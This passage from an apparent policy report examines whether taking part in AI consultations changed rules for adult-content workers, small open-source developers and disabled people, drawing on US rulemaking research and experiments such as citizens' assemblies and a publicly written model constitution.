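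These explanations make it less necessary to attribute the omissions to communities' absence from the drafting. Disabled people have the strongest organisations of the three groups, yet their chosen tools are missing from all five lists, just as hobbyists' projects are. But this is not a clean test, because disabled people's organisations seldom warned about losing tools and had mostly asked for accessibility and protection from bias, the two things that NIST's profile offers them.

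The European Commission's chapter explicitly protects one use, biomedicine, from over-restriction. A recital encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. Biomedicine is only an example of a general principle, so a novelist or a blind user could cite the principle too. Scientists chaired the drafting, and the danger of engineered diseases leads naturally to the question of what medical research might lose. No comparable sentence covers what writers might lose from filters on violence or sex, or what blind people might lose from limits on describing faces.

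## Whether taking part changes the rules

Disabled people's organisations followed the AI Act from its first proposal, yet none of the main risk lists protects the AI tools that disabled people choose to use. Taking part may not change the rules much. Political scientists have mostly tested whether it does on binding US regulations, few of which concern AI. There they can compare the proposed rule, the comments and the final text.

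### Who gets the changes they ask for

According to the literature review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence on US rules. But Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and concluded that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses filed a larger share of the comments. In what appears to be the same sample, businesses filed 57% of the comments, governments 19%, and other non-business commenters 22%, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation.

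Businesses might do better because they are richer, or because officials already favour them. To examine the role of wealth, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on 239 rulemakings under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. They then looked up the assets of the organisations that submitted them. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, against 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. The non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, roughly eleven times those of the non-profits that did not.

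The researchers measured success by searching for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule, but not in the draft. Wealthier companies scored higher, largely because their comments were more technical. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule, and every ten extra financial terms with about one. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* reports that companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms per comment, while smaller ones used around 100. On those figures, the difference in vocabulary alone would account for about 80 more matching words in the final rule.

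Campaign donations explained little of the companies' success. Among non-profits, the link between wealth and success was less clear, and organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer. That is discouraging for a group like the European Disability Forum, which bases its claim to be heard on how many people it represents.

Some evidence suggests that commenters don't need great resources to win changes. One of the five highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group. It asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to close an insider-trading loophole by covering the investments of banks' senior employees as well as the banks' own, and the SEC did so. Carpenter and colleagues cite an earlier study of thousands of comments on SEC rules that found no relationship between a commenter's resources and its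 ability to win changes.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest dataset, uses language models to link 42.3 million comments to 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies. Among comments matched to a provision that the agency rewrote, the agency took wording directly from 11% and put the substance of another 12% into its own words. For provisions that the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%. People who checked a sample of the cases labelled as direct borrowing agreed with 80% of them.

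These rates are high, but they apply only to comments on provisions that changed. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to an agency response. Agencies agreed with a quarter of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11%, and disagreed with 35%.

Love studied the comments that agencies cited in 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. A citation is therefore good evidence that an agency considered a comment, but poor evidence that the comment changed the rule. This is a reason not to read too much into NTIA's naming of about 50 commenters in its report on open-weight models.

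### Form letters and lawyers

A community with many members and little money might try a mass comment campaign, in which an organisation asks supporters to send the same letter. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2012 and 2016. The agency explicitly answered the vast majority, but its final rules seldom matched what the campaigns requested. Most form letters were only a few sentences for or against the proposal.

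Campaigns sometimes seem to work. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, then changed its proposal after heavy opposition. Balla and colleagues also mention case studies that credit campaigns with influencing organic food standards and the American do-not-call registry. These were simple questions on which millions of people had an opinion, unlike the threshold at which someone who modifies an AI model becomes its provider.

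In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments because the same organisation often sends both. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, for example, has one team that writes legal arguments and another that recruits supporters online. Judge-Lord therefore compared whole coalitions, but still found little evidence that campaigns directly made them more successful. Coalitions backed by more members of Congress did better, and campaigns do attract legislators' attention. However, legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run few campaigns.

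Who submits a comment may matter more than how many people sign it. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* reports that, in a sample of 182 rulemakings, community groups living with pollution and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Rules were more likely to change when public interest law organisations raised environmental justice. Those organisations may have chosen cases they were likely to win, but the result suggests that an organisation speaking for a community can achieve more than the community's own letter, at least where officials expect legal arguments.

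### Evidence on AI rules

Tran and colleagues found 40 federal AI dockets, from ten agencies, that had led to a published government response and together held 13,698 comments. They excluded attachments shorter than two pages because earlier work suggested these rarely had much substance. This and other exclusions left 2,664 comments. Individuals submitted about four-fifths of the 10,452 short comments removed, so the study covers few people like a blind user who needs only a paragraph to describe an app.

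Among the longer comments, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for the same length of text. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory of "information capture", which holds that companies get their way by overwhelming officials with technical material. But Tran and colleagues measured only what commenters supplied, not whether it changed the text of any rule.

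Companies may also have less need to write long letters, because they help define the problem before anyone opens a docket. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. According to Leach, they constructed accounts of AI's past and future and used them to argue for particular kinds of regulation. Senators who had heard mainly those accounts would probably ask a narrower range of questions.

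There is less evidence from Europe. Tallberg and colleagues measured what organisations wanted from the AI Act, but not what they got. They cite the political scientist Heike Klüver, whose research on EU lobbying treats a group's success as dependent on context, including the coalition it belongs to. Nobody seems to have studied the AI Act the way Carpenter and colleagues studied Dodd-Frank, and doing so would be hard without a public record of views on the amendments.

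California kept a better record than NTIA did of how it considered submissions. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions. Its final version summarises them and explains how the group used them. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions, so at most a quarter came from anyone else. The group also withheld the names of those who made each point, so a community could not show that it had caused a particular change.

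### Why effect is hard to prove

In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on its proposed Waters of the United States rule, and that 87.1% supported it. About 90% of the comments came from campaigns, mostly run by environmental groups that liked the proposal. The final rule matched what supporters wanted, but the draft already did, so the rule might have been the same without their comments. The same doubt applies to NTIA's report on open-weight models, since the agency had listed benefits of those models before it received any comments.

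Some comments restate the draft rule, so Carpenter and colleagues ignore any phrase already in it. They acknowledge that the commenter and the agency could still both have copied from a third document. This would be a serious problem in AI policy, where nearly everyone borrows from NIST. So many corporations used the phrase "risk-based" in the 2023 accountability docket that finding it in a later rule would not show whose letter, if any, it came from.

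Private meetings cause a different problem. When the Federal Reserve was limiting debit card fees, its officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and some larger regional banks, but not with any small banks. Small banks were exempt from the limit but feared it would become the norm for everyone, so they asked for a separate scale of fees. The Federal Reserve did not adopt the idea. Carpenter and colleagues suggest the lack of meetings with small banks as one possible explanation, though officials may simply have disliked the proposal.

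The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms dominated both the informal meetings and the detailed comments. If a company persuades officials before they publish a draft, its influence is already in the draft, so software that compares the draft with the final rule would not detect it. The software would also miss a company that talked officials out of proposing a rule.

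Lobbying continues after the comment period closes. Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed before publication. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

Researchers can't observe what the rules would have been if a group had not taken part, so they have to look for changes with few explanations other than the group's participation. The accessibility duty in the AI Act is one of the better examples, since the Commission's proposal lacked it and the European Disability Forum had asked for it in writing.

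### The three communities compared

| | Lawful adult content | Small open-source developers | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Steady through organisations such as ESWA; individuals mostly silent | Many individual letters in the US; mainly proxies in Europe | Strong in Europe through the European Disability Forum; dedicated hearings in the US |
| Attention | Some contact with officials; the recitals on the nudification ban do not mention performers | NTIA cited their proxies often and individuals hardly ever | The US Access Board published findings; EU officials recorded harms more than useful tools |
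| Result | A consent exception that covers performers | No US restriction on open weights; exemptions in the AI Act | An accessibility duty for high-risk systems, now postponed; most broader demands refused |
| Evidence that taking part caused it | Weak, because a ban on non-consensual images has to allow consent | Weak, because governments and large companies wanted similar terms | Fairly good |

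How much a group takes part does not predict very well what it gets. Small developers had the fewest people to follow a European process to the end, but arguably got the most favourable terms. Disabled people's organisations did the most work and won one important duty, though legislators refused to extend it to all AI systems. In the United States, disabled people had hearings designed for them, but the President then revoked the order the findings were meant to serve.

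Stigma seems to have affected how people took part more than whether they did, since developers wrote to NTIA themselves and sex workers relied on an organisation. The only fairly well-supported case of participation changing the rules involves disabled people, who have both strong organisations and a treaty requiring governments to consult them. It is unclear from this case which of the two advantages mattered.

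A better predictor of whether a group changes the rules might be whether someone powerful wants the same thing. The developers' interests matched those of Meta in Washington and of the French government in Brussels. Accessibility requirements are an exception, since they became law even though they cost companies money.

Three cases can support only very modest conclusions. Even if presence were unrelated to results, ranking the three communities on each, with no ties, would produce the same order one time in six by chance. The communities also dealt with different texts, and a ban on a type of app differs greatly from advice to a president. The comparison can still rule out simple claims, such as that groups that take part always win or that groups with few representatives always lose.

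None of the main risk lists protects the three communities' lawful uses. This is the only result all three shared, so differences in their presence cannot explain it either.

### What wider participation has delivered

The European AI & Society Fund, which gave ESWA grants over several years, reports that ESWA trained 32 sex workers in London and Glasgow to protect themselves against image-based abuse. In 2024 ESWA brought 50 activists together for a meeting on digital rights, and the following year 44 of its organisations wrote to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content. The Fund says that ESWA is now recognised as an expert. A funder has reason to present its grants as successes, but training sessions and letters are easy to verify. The grants clearly gave ESWA a presence in policy debates, but their effect on the AI Act remains unproven.

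Carpenter and colleagues think legal and technical help for poorer organisations may reduce inequality in rulemaking more than limits on political donations would. This depends on whether technical skill helps cause success, which they treat as plausible but unproven. Their advice fits the evidence on public interest lawyers. A lawyer who spends two days turning twenty users' accounts into a documented comment might do more for them than twenty separate letters would.

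**Targeted invitations.** Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI combined written submissions with 12 live events. According to Aaronson and Moreno, 549 people attended the events, with 345 at an online town hall, 140 at roundtables and 64 at roundtables with ministers. The government also received 510 submissions, about 20 times as many per head of population as NTIA received on open-weight models. It did not publish attendees' names, so outsiders can't check whether the events reached new people or just the usual participants.

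Colombia promoted its consultation on social media and got 73 responses, 42 of them from academia. The US Access Board's partnership with disability organisations looks more promising, because those organisations already knew the people officials needed to hear from.

In 2023 Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, ran an online citizens' assembly on high-risk AI and used foundation money to pay its 40 participants. They heard from experts and discussed AI in connection with government records, health records, browsing history and facial recognition. Aaronson writes that members of such assemblies generally come to understand AI and feel heard. But the US government was not involved in Zhang's assembly, so no official had to respond to its conclusions.

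Assemblies can also change which concerns come first. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public decisions about technology, organised some assemblies with OpenAI. Many participants worried more about losing skills and autonomy than about the safety of AI, which might be useful to someone drawing up a list of catastrophic risks.

Meta's "community forum" on bullying and harassment was much bigger. Nearly 6,000 users from 32 countries spent a weekend in December 2022 discussing 56 proposals, and a similar group answered the same questionnaires without discussion. Researchers can use the comparison group to see how discussion changed people's opinions, but not whether those opinions changed Meta's rules.

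In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked a group of Americans, chosen to be representative by income, geography, age and gender, to write principles for Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution", a written list of principles for their answers. The researchers trained one model on the public's list and compared it with a model trained on a list written by Anthropic's staff. According to the account Aaronson quotes, the public's model was "less biased across the board" and just as capable at core tasks.

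This experiment avoids the main difficulty in studying public comments because the participants' text went into the model and the staff's version shows what would have happened without them. However, the account comes from people close to the project, including two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project. Aaronson reports results on bias and ability but not on how often each model refused harmless requests, which a novelist or a blind user would most want to know. Taking part had an effect because a company agreed in advance to build what people wrote, which no agency can promise for a rule.

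### Cost, capture and tokenism

All this takes time and money, and delay can hurt people, as a slower ban on nudification apps would have done. But some methods take far less time and money than others. A panel would need about 3,000 members to be fairly sure of including someone whose use of AI is shared by only one person in a thousand, whereas an official can telephone an organisation of blind people in an afternoon. Officials can also send targeted invitations while a written consultation is open, so these need not cause delay.

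Some officials may try to save money by asking a language model what people who did not comment would have said. Spangher and colleagues tested something close to this on 558 dockets, using GPT-5 and several smaller or older models. Only 18% to 30% of the points the models raised matched one in a real comment. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of human claims and 0.8% of those from GPT-5 mini. Giving a model a role, such as a trade unionist, changed which side it took more than it changed which real arguments it made. Newer models may do better, but a model would still struggle to describe a use that nobody has written down.

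A more serious objection is that organised groups could capture the process. Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, notes that groups speaking for marginalised people regularly neglect their most vulnerable members while calling work on those members' behalf central to their mission. Grants could make this worse, because an organisation that knows how to please a funder may crowd out one that knows the community better. In Europe, a single fund pays for the AI work of both ESWA and the European Disability Forum, so its priorities affect two of the three communities compared here.

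Broad coalitions offer some protection. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Dwidar's finding that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of varied organisations. Members of such a coalition can also challenge one another's claims about whom they represent. But Carpenter and colleagues read the same research as showing that influential coalitions tend to be better funded, so a coalition of volunteers may still have little influence.

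Critics are right to call consultation tokenism when officials invite people after making the decisions, as campaigners say happened with the late civil society workshop on the EU's Code of Practice. Holding it before the first draft would have cost no more, and the groups could have argued about which risks belonged on the list.
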